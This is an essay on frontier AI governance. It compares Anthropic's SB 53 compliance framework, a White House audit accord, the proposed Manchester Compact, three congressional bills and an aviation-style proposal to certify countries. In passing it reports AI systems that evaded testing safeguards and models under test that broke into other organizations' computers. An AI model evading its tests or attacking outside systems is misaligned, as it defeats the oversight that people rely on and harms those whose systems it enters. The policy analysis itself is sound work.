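In December 2025, the AI developer Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary promises instead of writing a different safety policy for each country. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to do this, because California can fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks. A cautious lawyer would limit the legal document to promises the company is sure to keep and put more ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. The company could later weaken that policy without breaking the law, as Airbnb did when it withdrew its offer to delete Americans' data. So one document for several governments can save work and still contain little more than the laws require.

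### What the existing arrangements can do

A common system of rules can give governments a shared text, get them to accept one another's evidence, inspect companies, or keep products off the market. For drug trials, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) provides only the shared text. National regulators accept foreign data, send inspectors and refuse drugs, and companies follow the text because regulators have those powers.

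| AI arrangement | Common text | Acceptance of others' evidence | Inspection | Refusal of market access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International standards bodies | Yes | If a law or customer accepts the certificate | By private auditors | No |
| Network of government AI institutes | Shared testing methods | Voluntary | No, though members test models together | No |
| White House accord | Yes, for six companies | None announced | By outside auditors | No |
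| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Yes | Undecided | By independent experts | None proposed so far |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for the EU | No general duty | By the Commission | Yes, after a model is on the market |

The best-known technical standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization manages its AI. Private auditors certify companies against it. A well-managed company can still build a dangerous model, so certification cannot replace tests of what the model can do.

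The network of government AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members. Its members have tested models together, including in different languages, and compared their methods. This makes it easier for one institute to trust another's results. But no institute is required to trust them, and the network has no power to enter a developer's offices.

The United States has preferred agreements with companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan based on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitments are only morally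 binding, so nobody can fine a company for breaking them, and the plan's value will depend heavily on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

Other governments want more. Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. According to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, governments and developers meeting in Paris in November pledged to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

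British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

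Britain is seeking this G20 compact before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). ICH's regulators, by contrast, could already refuse to approve drugs when they wrote E6. Even if the G20 agreed to the compact, Britain would need new powers to enforce it in full. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that the compact needs support from the United States and China.

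### Bills in Congress

American legislation could matter more than any of these agreements, because an American regulator could inspect OpenAI or Anthropic without relying on a contract or another government's permission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

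| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards that also cover internal use |

The MONITOR Act would require AI systems to be approved before they reach the market, as drugs are. Other countries could then rely on American approvals, as some smaller drug regulators already do for medicines. They would save the cost of their own tests, but their safety would depend on how carefully American regulators assessed the systems.

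The SAFE AI Act deals better with dangers that arise before a sale, since evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, and models could change a great deal in that time, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

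None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a clear change for the FRONTIER Act, whose original July version was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In a September letter to senators, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had demanded that federal law not override stronger state laws and that independent audits be mandatory.

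Anthropic circulated a draft bill of its own. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. If Hashim is right, the draft does not fit Bradford's theory, which predicts that a company that has accepted the whole European Code, as Anthropic has, will lobby for equally strict rules at home.

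### A proposal modeled on aviation

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. This is probably the most useful proposal for an international body. It borrows partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits national regulators. The United States limits flights by airlines from countries whose regulators fall short of those standards, so airlines can lose business if their country's regulator is poor.

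Unlike the voluntary arrangements, the proposal includes a penalty. Its argument has roughly five premises:

1. Advanced AI developed in one country can harm people in others.
2. Governments can agree on minimum standards for supervising developers.
3. An international organization can judge whether a country meets those standards.
4. Other countries will refuse goods that depend on AI from a country that fails, and may stop selling it specialized chips.
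5. Losing those goods markets and chips will cost the country more than proper supervision would.

The first premise is easy to accept after the summer of 2026, when models under test broke into other organizations' computers, because such attacks can easily cross borders.

Common rules are plausible for basic procedures. The EU, California and New York already agree that developers should write a safety framework, assess risks and report serious incidents. It would be harder to agree on how much danger is too much. The immediate obstacle is American opposition. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation because it fears the effect on innovation, and that President Trump has called existential risks from AI a "hoax."

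Certifying countries has advantages over certifying models. The four American developers in GovAI's study of release dates together released a language model about every eight days on average. An international body could not examine each one, but it could check whether a national regulator had enough experts and used its powers. A national regulator could also inspect models that a company uses only internally, which checks at the point of sale would miss.

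AI tests also become outdated quickly. ICH took more than eight years to replace the second version of E6 with the third, and a list of AI tests could be useless much sooner than that. The international text would have to describe duties, such as retesting a model after a major change, and leave the choice of tests to people who can update it within weeks.

The fourth premise is the weakest, especially in research. A customs officer can stop a shipment of pills but cannot tell whether a contractor used a banned model to summarize the safety reports behind them. Regulators would have to rely on declarations from each company in the chain, and a duty could get lost between companies, as it can with contracts. Governments could more easily block a hosted model at its source than one that thousands of companies have downloaded.

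The fifth might hold for a small country that hoped to attract developers with lax rules, but it is much less likely to hold for the United States or China. ICH's founding regions all had medicines to sell one another, whereas many governments that want international AI oversight buy their most advanced models from American companies. Refusing those models could hurt the buyers more than the sellers. Governments also treat advanced AI as a strategic asset, so they may keep foreign inspectors away from their best models even if they agree with the standards.

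As a more modest first step, governments could accept the same outside evaluation. An auditor hired under the White House accord might also do the independent evaluation that the European Code requires. Both governments would need to know which version of the model the auditor tested, how much access the developer gave, and whether the developer could remove anything from the report. The AI Office could accept the test results without accepting an American decision that the model was safe enough to sell.

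### Reasons to keep some rules separate

When countries accept a single evaluation, they save work but lose a second chance to catch a mistake. Suppose an evaluation misses a particular danger 10% of the time. If the EU and the United States each commission their own, and the errors are independent, both will miss the danger only 1% of the time. If both evaluators use the same test, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed. Governments would therefore gain the most from a second evaluation when it uses a different method.

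Separate rules also let governments learn from one another. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. California and New York could study this tradeoff by comparing reports filed under their different deadlines. If a developer reports the same incident to both states, officials can check whether New York's 72-hour report was accurate or whether the extra days California allows produced a better account. California's reports are confidential, which would make the comparison hard for outsiders, so the two states would have to publish the results.

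Differences in how governments decide which AI developers and models to regulate can keep a bad standard from applying everywhere. New York replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold. A company with too little revenue to face New York's fuller duties could still train a model that passes the EU threshold. If every government used revenue, none would require a full risk assessment from that company.

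Local needs vary too. A country whose hospitals use AI in a language that developers rarely test may care more about wrong medical advice than about cyberattacks. Its government could reasonably require extra tests even if it accepted foreign evidence about other dangers.

Differences between countries' rules are more useful for some duties than for others. Governments learn little by making a developer report the same break-in on several different forms, and if they define an incident differently, some may not be told about it. They could agree on what counts as an incident and what access an outside evaluator needs, while still choosing their own tests and deciding how much risk to allow.
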